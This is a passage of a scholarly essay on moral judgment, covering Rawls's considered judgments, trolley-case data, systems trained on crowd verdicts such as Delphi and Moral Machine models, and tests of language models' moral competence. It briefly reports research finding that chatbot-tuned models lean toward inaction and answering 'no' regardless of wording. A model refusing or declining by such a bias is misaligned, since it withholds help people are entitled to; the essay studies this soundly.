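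The two readings give different reasons for starting from considered judgments. Someone describing Anna's conception starts from the judgments she makes calmly and confidently because they represent it most accurately. When Anna is deciding what to think, she starts from them because they seem to her the most likely to be right. If the man who undervalues his daughters came to suspect that his upbringing had misled him, he would have a reason to stop relying on his judgment about them, even if it accurately represented his conception.

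On the deliberative reading, the evidence is the proposition that Ned may not throw the switch, and the second line of the argument is different. Anna starts from that proposition and looks for a principle that explains why he may not throw it, rather than why she thinks so. This version doesn't claim that any principle is operative, so it doesn't need a premise linking operative principles to correct ones. It does need some reason to trust her starting point. She may lack one, but the same is true of any belief she reasons from.

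Psychology can still affect her deliberation, mostly by giving her reasons for doubt. If she learns that her verdict on Denise changes when she reads about Frank first, or that she objects more to pushing someone than to pulling a lever, she can ask whether order or muscular force could matter morally. If not, she should trust those verdicts less. If she learned instead that everyone shares the principle of double effect, she could no longer attribute her reluctance about Ned to her Catholic school, but she would still have to decide whether the principle is a good one.

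In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argued that an agent's intentions do not, in general, determine whether an act is permissible. He thought double effect appeals to us because we confuse what a person may do with how well he reasoned in deciding to do it. Suppose that Oscar throws the switch because he hates the man in front of the heavy object and wants him dead, knowing that this will also save the five. Under Mikhail's rules, the man's death is now Oscar's goal, so the act is forbidden and Oscar ought to let the five die. Many people would prefer to say that he may throw the switch but that his reason for doing so is vile. That judgment is evidence against double effect as a principle of permissibility, and anyone who shares it on reflection can weigh it against the judgments about Ned that support the principle.

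## Systems trained to reproduce people's moral verdicts

Someone who only wants to predict what people will say about Ned doesn't have to decide whether he may throw the switch. She could collect a few million verdicts and train a neural network to match them without ever stating a principle. Researchers have built several such systems since the late 2010s, and the developers of the best-known one trace its method to Rawls.

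A system like this might learn any of four things, and Ned's case shows how different they are.

| What the system might learn | What it would have to get right about Ned | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded verdicts | That 55% of the people in the records approved | Observational |
| The competence behind them | What led each person to approve or disapprove, such as seeing the man as a means | Descriptive |
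| How people acquire that competence | How a child comes to care whether a harm is a means, and from what experience | Explanatory |
| The justified principles | Whether Ned may throw the switch | Normative |

Training rewards only a match with the recorded verdicts. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents approved of an act, and that the system outputs a probability *p* that a respondent will approve. The usual training penalty, averaged over the respondents, is

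−*s* log *p* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *s*, so the best output for Ned is 0.55. The penalty is the same whether the system reaches that number by working out that the man on the loop is a means, by reacting to a word in the story, or by looking it up in a list. The formula has no term for anyone's mind or childhood, or for what Ned ought to do.

The number 0.55 isn't anybody's verdict either, since each person said yes or no.

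The system might still learn the competence. If a short list of rules produced the verdicts, those rules are probably their most compact summary, and a network that has to predict millions of varied verdicts with limited capacity may learn something similar. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the records including cases where the real rules and their rivals give different verdicts.

### Two models with the same fit

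The trolley percentages that Hauser and colleagues reported lack such a case. Let *M* be 1 if the harm is a means and 0 if it is a by-product, and let *P* be 1 if the agent pushes someone and 0 if he or she throws a switch. Here are two models of the approval rate:

- Added effects: 80.5 − 25.5*M* − 44*P*
- Interaction: 80.5 − 25.5*M* − 44(*M* × *P*)

In the added-effects model, pushing always subtracts 44 points, while in the interaction model it does so only when the harm is a means.

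| Case | Act | Harm | Recorded | Added effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Switch | By-product | 89 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Oscar | Switch | By-product | 72 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Ned | Switch | Means | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Frank | Push | Means | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Not in the data | Push | By-product | – | 36.5 | 80.5 |

The Denise and Oscar stories have the same features, so each model must predict the same percentage for both, and the average of the two observed percentages minimizes the squared error. Ned's percentage then determines the penalty for using someone as a means, and Frank's determines the penalty for pushing. Both models miss Denise and Oscar by 8.5 points and match the other two exactly, so they fit equally well by any measure. Asking another million people about the same four stories would make the percentages more precise, but the two models would still fit equally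 well.

When someone pushes a person and harms him only as a by-product, the added-effects model predicts that most people will condemn the act, and the interaction model predicts that most will approve. Greene and colleagues (2009) tested this kind of case in the narrow-footbridge experiment in *Pushing moral buttons*, and the results favour the interaction model. They support the predicted pattern rather than the exact figure of 80.5, because the participants judged different stories. Bago's group found that pattern reliably only in Western countries, so a system trained on verdicts from elsewhere might need a different model.

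The figure of 36.5% comes from adding the effects in percentage points. If the effects instead add on the log-odds scale, as in many models of choice, the added-effects model predicts about 29%.

A system that reads the stories as text can reach the same fit in more ways. The word "shove" appears only in Frank's story, so a model that subtracts 44 points for the word rather than the act fits all four stories equally well. If the wording were changed to "tipped the man over the railing", that model would predict 55% approval for Frank.

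### Finding what a readable theory missed

Real datasets are much larger than this, and the largest comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which people a self-driving car should spare. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 15 million of the visitors' choices, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must either stay in its lane and kill one group of pedestrians or swerve and kill another.

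They began with a model that anyone can read. It gives each kind of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a value *u*, and adds up the values of everyone on a side. It also subtracts a penalty if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and another if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is then

e^(*v*-left) / (e^(*v*-left) + e^(*v*-right))

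where *v* is the total for a side. This model has 22 parameters. They compared it with a neural network of more than 3,000 parameters that received the same facts about each dilemma but no theory of how to combine them. They trained both on 80% of the choices and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
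| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties together | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Values, penalties and the features found with the network's help | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The bottom row shows the best possible score for a system that gives one answer per dilemma. People disagree about the same dilemma, so such a system must get the minority's answers wrong. Most of the network's mistakes therefore come from disagreement among people. The network did worse than the readable models when the dataset was small but overtook them as the dataset grew, which suggested that the readable theory had missed some regularity in people's choices.

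Researchers usually look for such regularities where a theory fits the data worst. Agrawal and colleagues explain why this fails with very large datasets. If each record is the true value plus random noise, the average squared gap between the theory and the records is the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. With millions of different dilemmas, the largest gaps will mostly be noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked where the readable theory differed most from the network's predictions, because the network had smoothed out much of the noise.

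The biggest of these disagreements concerned a car heading for a person who was crossing illegally, with an animal crossing legally in the other lane. Most participants chose to swerve and spare the person. The readable model often predicted the opposite, because its combined penalties for illegal crossing and swerving outweighed the extra value it gave a human over an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, whoever is breaking the law. The model then mispredicted cases involving criminals, whom participants protected less, so the researchers added an exception. After four rounds of such changes, the readable model predicted as well as the network.

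They then tested three of the new effects on fresh participants. In a choice between a human and a dog, people saved a criminal less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They also held illegal crossing against a child and an adult together more than against a child alone, much as the law excuses children who don't understand that they are doing wrong. (The results for this effect were slightly mixed, since one of the four differences that Agrawal and colleagues had predicted did not appear.)

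This seems to be the best use so far of a trained system for studying moral judgment. The network serves as a tool for developing a theory in words that makes predictions about new cases. But the readable model and the network are equally accurate despite working quite differently, as with the two trolley models. The new experiments confirm that the features affect people's choices, but they don't show that people's minds combine them by adding up weights. The website's designers built their dilemmas around six contrasts, including old against young and humans against animals. Participants may have responded to these contrasts partly because the dilemmas made them starker than real accidents usually do.

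Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) later tried to make the network itself interpretable in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with only about 104,000 parameters, and it predicted 77.1% of choices on dilemmas not used in training. They also generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much each character's presence on a side changed the model's output. A pregnant woman raised the probability of saving her side by 12 percentage points and a baby in a stroller by 11, while a criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4.

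On this list an old woman ranks below a cat, although participants in the Moral Machine strongly preferred saving humans to saving animals. The numbers are averages over many kinds of groups, so they may not show what the system would output for a choice between an old woman and a cat. Goel and colleagues also found that the output could change when they swapped the order of the two groups, and they corrected for this by averaging both orders. They conclude that "moral competence does not require large pretrained models". Their result shows that predicting these choices accurately doesn't require one, but whether the small network has anything like a participant's competence is a separate question. The effect of order gives some reason to doubt that it does.

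Comparing language models with people on the same dilemmas requires similar care. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures agreement by the average effect of each of nine factors, such as age and legality, on a model's choices. A model could match people on all nine averages and still differ from them in how the factors combine, for instance in whether crossing illegally counts less against a child than against an adult.

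### Models that copy the way people decide

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, argue that most people who fit models to moral choices don't ask whether the models reach decisions the way people do. They study decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people said they cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features in favour of each patient and chose whoever had more. A linear model can't represent the first rule, because it gives every extra dependent the same weight. A neural network can learn the rule, but nobody could then find it among the network's parameters.

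Their own models have two stages. In the first, a rule for each feature edits the information, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". In the second, a fixed rule combines the edited features into a choice. They fit the models to one person's decisions at a time and report that the models predict at least as well as earlier ones.

Fitting a model to one person at a time suits the search for an I-morality much better than averaging a crowd, but different rules can still fit the same choices equally well. If every patient in the data had either no dependents or one, a person who counts dependents would make the same choices as a person who only checks whether there are any. Telling them apart would require patients with more than one dependent. Cousins and colleagues also chose the form of their models partly from the rules that people report using. These are express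 principles, and the trolley experiments give reason to doubt that people can always report the operative ones.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) also aims for a theory people can read. It groups situations into moral contexts learned from human judgments. Its model assigned 82% of scenarios to the right context, compared with 54% for a standard classifier. This measures how accurately the model sorts situations, but does not show whether people do something similar before they judge.

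People may also change their minds when they talk a case through. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that a fixed model, even a readable one, doesn't reflect the justifications that emerge in discussion. A model fitted to people's first answers can at best describe their judgments before the discussion.

### Errors in the training data

The discussion so far has treated each recorded verdict as if it showed the competence of the person who gave it. But a verdict also depends on performance. A "yes" from a visitor who misread the story, clicked the wrong button or was in a hurry is recorded the same way as a "yes" from one who thought for an hour.

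Some errors in the data are easy to spot. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 participants, 99.4% let the car kill the four people. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which only 11% to 26% of participants chose to kill the humans. They treat the 99.4% result as noise, but chance disagreement could hardly produce it with so many answers. A fault in the records or one visitor answering repeatedly seems more likely. The network predicted 17%, within the range for the similar dilemmas, so in this case training removed an error.

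Training can't remove an error that many people make in the same way. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated women and athletes in the car's path as halfway between legal and illegal crossers, but treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to save the people they valued more and interpreted the missing signal in a way that justified it. Rawls would probably call this partiality and discard the verdicts. The network learned the pattern because it was regular, and anyone who corrects a theory to match the network will add the pattern to the theory too.

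Researchers could instead filter the verdicts before training by Rawls's 1971 conditions, which would remove verdicts from people who were hesitant, upset or had something to gain. Few visitors to a website about imaginary accidents have anything to gain, but many may hesitate, and a form with only two buttons doesn't record this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that training language models on people's choices made the models agree with people more and express indecision more often, but still not in the right cases. To apply Rawls's filter, researchers would have to record how sure people were, how long they took and what state they were in.

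Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude more useful data. Even if researchers waived the ban on imaginary cases, the requirement that competent judges agree would remove Ned's case, and perhaps Oscar's. Training a model on only Denise's and Frank's cases would not show whether the verdicts depend on pushing someone or on using someone. Cases on which people disagree are often the ones that distinguish rival theories of moral competence.

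Another condition in Rawls's 1951 paper excludes verdicts that people reach by consciously applying a principle. Hauser and colleagues think that most people have no ready intuition about stem cell research and reason their way to a view once they have learned the details. A dataset that mixes such topics with trolley cases contains both intuitive and reasoned verdicts, without labels to tell them apart.

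Whether a filter should drop verdicts people gave in anger depends on whether emotion is part of performance, as in the strong version of Hauser's view, or part of competence, as Prinz thinks. The father who undervalues his daughters' education would pass Rawls's 1971 filter, and a system trained on the filtered verdicts of many such fathers would reproduce their prejudice with less noise.

### Delphi

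The most ambitious attempt to train a system on moral verdicts is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released in October 2021. It takes a short description of an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a verdict, such as "it's bad". *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a 2021 preprint, first described the system, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. Their co-authors include Sydney Levine, who worked on the models of intention and of shared fishing.

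The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations with short moral comments. The rest came from three smaller datasets of stories, social biases and situations with a clear moral answer. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgments were mostly educated, white and in the United States. The judgments cover manners as well as morals, because the researchers doubt that there is a coherent line between them.

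Jiang and colleagues say that Rawls's 1951 paper foreshadowed their method. They describe Rawls as proposing that a philosopher present many situations to various people and look for patterns in their answers. They add that Rawls later let principles of justice correct those patterns, and that Delphi carries out only the half of this process that starts from judgments.

Delphi resembles Rawls's procedure, but its developers left out his selection of competent judges and considered judgments. Rawls also wanted principles that a person could apply consciously, whereas Delphi consists of eleven billion numerical parameters. Even in its original 1951 form, his procedure allowed a principle to override a judgment.

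On examples held back from the Norm Bank, Delphi gave the crowdworkers' verdict 92.8% of the time. Language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had not trained on the Norm Bank and are now several years old, did so 60% to 80% of the time. Delphi's score mainly shows observational adequacy, since the held-back examples came from the same four sources as the training examples.

A better test is to change a detail and see how the verdict changes. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations, adding more and more context. When an addition made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, and it moved by about the right amount in 74.5% of cases. These comparisons are close to a linguist's minimal pairs, so they are stronger evidence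 than the headline score that Delphi has learned something about which features matter. But the researchers chose the pairs themselves, and people can agree on a verdict for many different reasons.

The way Delphi learned is weak evidence about how children learn. It reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments. But unlike any child, Delphi started as a language model that had already trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it presumably full of praise and blame, and that other researchers had then trained to answer common-sense questions. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a learner needs little moral instruction.

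Delphi also makes mistakes that people hardly ever make. Jiang and colleagues say the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs" caused trouble, and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their concession that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that Delphi labelled "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. A system would produce errors like these if it let a pleasant phrase offset a terrible one, or followed the associations of single words. Some people's moral competence may include a rule that trades harms against benefits, but almost nobody's rule lets new jobs make up for genocide.

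The researchers tried two repairs. They trained Delphi+ on additional judgments about queries that Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration. They also built a hybrid version that breaks a query into parts, so that "shooting a bear to save your child" yields "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It collects Delphi's verdicts on each part and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed, such as a rule against killing. It then searches for the set of verdicts that violates the fewest logical constraints and discards the rest.

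Jiang and colleagues present this as a step towards reflective equilibrium. It does combine judgments with principles, but the program overrules verdicts using rules from a book by the philosopher Gert, and none of the crowdworkers has reconsidered a judgment. In the linguistic analogy, Gert's rules are express principles, so adding them may improve the outputs without making the system a better description of anyone's moral competence.

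### Predicting verdicts or giving them

When Delphi went public, visitors quickly found outputs that favoured the rich, were racist or sexist, or supported genocide. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required visitors to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues audited Delphi, which they described as a model trained on crowdsourced judgments to output "moral prescriptions". They objected both to its bad outputs and to any attempt to automate ethical decisions in this way. Hare had made the same complaint against Rawls. A record of what some Americans judged is evidence about those Americans, and a system that turns it into advice for anyone who types a question wrongly treats it as evidence about what people should do. Talat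 and colleagues thought researchers would do better to study the systems people use now or soon will, and to make those systems transparent, democratic and accountable.

In the journal version of the Delphi study, Jiang and colleagues answer that they designed Delphi to predict descriptive moral judgments, not to prescribe a "moral truth", and that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments. This is the psychological reading of the evidence, and on that reading the project is legitimate. Talat and colleagues could reply that outputs such as "you shouldn't" look like advice, since a prediction would take the form "most of these crowdworkers think you shouldn't". The disclaimer helps, but Jiang and colleagues also speak of teaching machines with "moral textbooks", and a textbook is normally meant to teach what is true, not just to record what people believe.

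The Delphi researchers' own test for bias shows how hard it is to keep to the psychological reading. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed every group should have every right, and counted any other output as a sign of bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of about 8,100 statements, most often for poor people and people from regions in conflict. When the researchers changed the wording to say that a group *should have* the right, the failures fell to 0.2%, so some of the original failures may have described how the world treats these groups.

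The test is based on a good moral assumption. But if the crowdworkers would have denied poor people some right, an output that denied it would accurately predict their verdicts, and a system that corrected it would predict them less well.

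## Tests of what lies behind language models' moral judgments

Delphi gives moral verdicts because researchers trained it on 1.7 million of them. A general language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a large amount of ordinary text, and its developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully. Moral verdicts make up only a small part of its training data, but if someone asks it about Ned, it will answer and usually give a reason.

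The reason a language model gives for a moral verdict tells us less than a person's would. Many people in the trolley experiments distinguished harm as a means from harm as a by-product but couldn't state the distinction. A model has been trained on Foot, Thomson and decades of commentary on both, so it can state the principle of double effect and list the objections to it, but it might not follow the principle in its verdicts. It would then have the express principle without the operative one, the reverse of what is common in people.

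Most researchers have not looked for this difference. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that most test whether a model's verdicts match people's.

### Competence and imitation

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a road-map for better tests in *Nature*. One of the colleagues was Joshua May, who with Adam Feltz had earlier combined the studies of means and by-products. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by May's university, Haas and her colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

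Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the road-map starts from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. When a person judges well, we usually attribute this to her competence. The same inference is risky for a language model, which may have reached the same answer in a different way. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. A model that condemns Frank may have worked out that he uses a man as a means, or it may be repeating what people have written about the footbridge case on thousands of web pages.

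Their remedy is to write cases that are absent from models' training data and in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. UAB Reporter mentions an example involving artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, which could happen if the man's father donated the sperm. A model that had only learned to associate overlapping family relations with incest might condemn this arrangement, although nobody has committed incest.

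The road-map raises two more problems. The first is that moral verdicts depend on many considerations at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test therefore varies both relevant and irrelevant details and checks that only the relevant ones change the answer. The second is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures, and a model can answer from many moral points of view without having a settled one of its own. May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

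Haas and colleagues took their terms from linguistics, but they use "competence" differently from Mikhail. For Mikhail, it is whatever system of moral knowledge produces a person's judgments, so a gangster has one. For Haas and colleagues, competence requires appropriate outputs based on relevant considerations, so a gangster may have little or none. Their sense is closer to that of Rawls, who in 1951 described a competent judge as someone with the traits needed to judge well.

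The two senses of moral competence can give opposite results for the same model. Greene found that people object more to a harm when the agent inflicts it with their own muscular force. If a language model showed the same pattern, Mikhail would treat it as some evidence that the model has acquired the competence people have. An evaluator following the road-map would have to decide whether muscular force matters morally and, if it doesn't, count the model's response to it as a fault. Unlike Mikhail's programme, the road-map needs a moral premise about which considerations are relevant. Conversely, a model could respond to all the right considerations by following rules that no human mind uses.

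### Changing one feature, or only the wording

*A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 already showed the contrast between the trolley and the footbridge. But those stories are so famous that this result is almost no evidence about the facsimile problem. Even so, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, found a marked mismatch between a GPT model's decisions and people's on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas.

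In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues had a language model write new stories from templates that fixed what caused what. Each story came in eight versions, which varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 then rated how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm. Both the people and the models rated harm used as a means as less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect.

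Like the 2015 study by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, this test checks an intermediate step as well as the verdict. The stories were also new, so the models could not repeat published answers. But a language model wrote them, perhaps in wording that makes the agent's plan unusually clear to another language model. The averages also don't show whether a model condemned the particular acts it had rated as intended. Both models are now several generations old.

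Language models have done worse on tests that change the wording. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others a good outcome against a moral rule. When a moral rule was at stake, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did.

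This might have been a moral rule, since people also tend to think that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by omission, and a model could have picked up an exaggerated version of that principle. So in a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, but people did not.

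A preference for inaction could be part of someone's moral grammar, but a preference for the word "no" couldn't, because it reverses the verdict on the same act when the question is reworded. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in dilemmas closer to everyday life, adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the additional training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training.

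*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* examined earlier work that gave language models Moral Machine dilemmas. Even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers, and the paper concludes that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not stand.

Other researchers keep the wording fixed and vary a feature that should not matter. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas that differed in people's protected attributes, and found significant biases in every model. Here again a model could be competent in one sense but not the other, because many Moral Machine participants also cared about who the victims were.

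The hardest part for the models may be picking out which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, a third sense of the term. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the short, tidy stories that researchers usually use, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. Such stories leave the reader little to sort out, since nearly every detail in a trolley story, for example, is relevant. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones in new stories, several models did significantly worse than people.

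Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute pessimistic readings of such results for today's most capable systems, although Lazar was one of Kilov's co-authors. The models in these studies also differ greatly in age and ability, so a failure by Claude 3.5 is weak evidence about a system released in 2026.

The explanations that models give seem to depend on when they give them. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes MoralLens, a set of 640 variants of the trolley problem tested on more than 50 models. Its creators, Keenan Samway and colleagues, reported in 2025 that models appealed mostly to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least one of these kinds of explanation must be a poor guide to how the models reach their verdicts.

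### Whether the answers form a ranking

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Someone who thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than disrespect, should also think cruelty is worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity. If a model's answers lack it, no ranking of the wrongs by seriousness fits all of them.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast using seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory on which moral concerns fall into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each question described two wrongs in a sentence each, violating different principles, and asked which was morally worse. The researchers wrote out the 21 possible pairs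 of principles with six groups of sentences, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether. They read off the probability that the model gave to answering "1" or "2", so they didn't need to repeat any question.

Let P(*x*, *y*) be the probability that a model picks *x* as worse than *y*. A set of choices passes the weak test if some single ranking exists such that, for every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 1/2. In the strict test, the probability must be at least 9/10. The mixture test allows a model to have many rankings and draw one of them at random for each answer. This is more demanding than it sounds, since it requires among other things that

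P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − P(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1

If a model picks *x* over *y* nine times in ten, and *y* over *z* nine times in ten, then at least eight in ten of its rankings must put *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, so it must pick *x* over *z* at least eight times in ten.

| Test | Sets that passed, of 60 | GPT-5.2's sets, of 12 | Models that passed after averaging, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: one ranking, followed at least half the time | 36 | 10 | 4 |
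| Strict: one ranking, followed at least nine times in ten | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Mixture: a ranking drawn at random each time | 13 | 5 | 4 |

Wasson and colleagues' description of the structure they found as partial and unstable is fair, but the weak result is much better than chance. Twenty-one two-way choices can come out in 2,097,152 ways, and only 5,040 of them (7!) correspond to a ranking, so a model that guessed would pass about once in 416 sets. Whatever orders the answers may be fairly simple, however. Within every group of sentences, human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts, so a model that responded only to how bad things sounded could often pass.

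Changing the order of presentation was more disruptive. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the model's ranking or the places where it had none. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. If a questionnaire always listed the principles in the same sequence, a program that answered "1" every time would pass even the strict test, but swapping the order would reverse its ranking.

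Averaging hides how much a model's choices vary. Suppose a model picks physical harm over disloyalty 94% of the time when the harm comes first and 14% of the time when it comes second. The average is 54%, which looks like a mild preference, though the model mostly picks whichever it reads first. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking with physical harm at the top and loyalty at the bottom, as most people do. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. From the averages alone, a reader would conclude that the models share a stable moral outlook with each other and with us.

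People's judgments also shift with order, as the studies of philosophers showed. But an earlier study that asked the same sort of questions found people's choices transitive, so the models' inconsistency isn't simply what anyone would show on such a questionnaire.

It is less clear what we can conclude about moral grammar from the failures. Mikhail's rules sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory but don't rank them by how wrong they are, so a person could follow the rules faithfully and still be erratic about whether insulting a priest is worse than betraying a team. Wasson and colleagues also had to switch off the models' reasoning, because they needed the probabilities of the first word. Models that reason before answering may do better. But if a model writes out the principle of double effect and then answers accordingly, its verdict is poor evidence for the principle, for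 the same reason that Rawls set aside verdicts people reached by consciously applying a principle.

### The same question in another language

If a model has one set of moral principles, translating the question should not change its answer. Yet Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the story in a foreign language. These people presumably had the same moral principles in both languages, and one explanation for the difference is that a foreign language dulls the emotional response.

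A language model learns each language from a different body of text, so a difference between its judgments in two languages might reflect a difference in what it learned. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposed that a language carries traces of how well its speakers' institutions work. Where officials are corrupt, people may write more forgivingly about paying a bribe for a permit, and a model might learn this attitude. Powdthavee tested six models on dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a lot.

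The first study collected 48,128 ratings, which supported none of its hypotheses. Powdthavee suspected that naming a bribe had triggered the same trained disapproval in every language. The second study therefore used three kinds of story: explicit ones that named the institutional problem, ambiguous ones that included the problem without naming it, and ordinary personal dilemmas as controls.

Powdthavee's main prediction was that answers would vary more between languages on the ambiguous stories than on the explicit ones. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not significant (p = 0.086). Answers did vary more on the ambiguous stories than on the controls (p = 0.007). Powdthavee also tested whether answers in two languages differed more when their speakers' institutions differed more. Across all nine languages, the correlation for the ambiguous stories was 0.16 and not significant.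 A clear association emerged only when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a decision made after seeing the data. Answers in Hindi were the most permissive, though Bengali speakers face more corruption.

So the evidence for Powdthavee's hypothesis is thin. The similarity between languages may be more informative. Even on the ambiguous story with the greatest variation, the standard deviation across languages was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A single system might lie behind the answers in all nine languages, or chatbot training might teach the same cautious tone in each. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

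### Looking for moral concepts inside the models

Researchers can't directly edit a person's idea of loyalty, but they can do something similar to a language model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in the activations of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models formed seven pairs, each made up of a model trained only to predict text and the same model after further training to follow instructions.

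They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for loyalty, they averaged the activations for the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting ones. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and checked whether posts about loyalty lay further along the loyalty direction than comparison posts did. The labelled posts lay further along the matching direction for every foundation in all seven models that had only learned to predict text. The weakest separations are slight, however. The researchers report only that a labelled post would lie further along than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

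Such a correlation might play no part in what the model outputs, so Yu and colleagues also intervened. While a model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values, they added or subtracted a multiple of one foundation's direction, such as loyalty, in its activations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted in proportion to the amount added. They also broke the directions down into narrower features. In one Llama model, the direction for care split into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress. Steering with the ten best features worked at least as well as using the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases.

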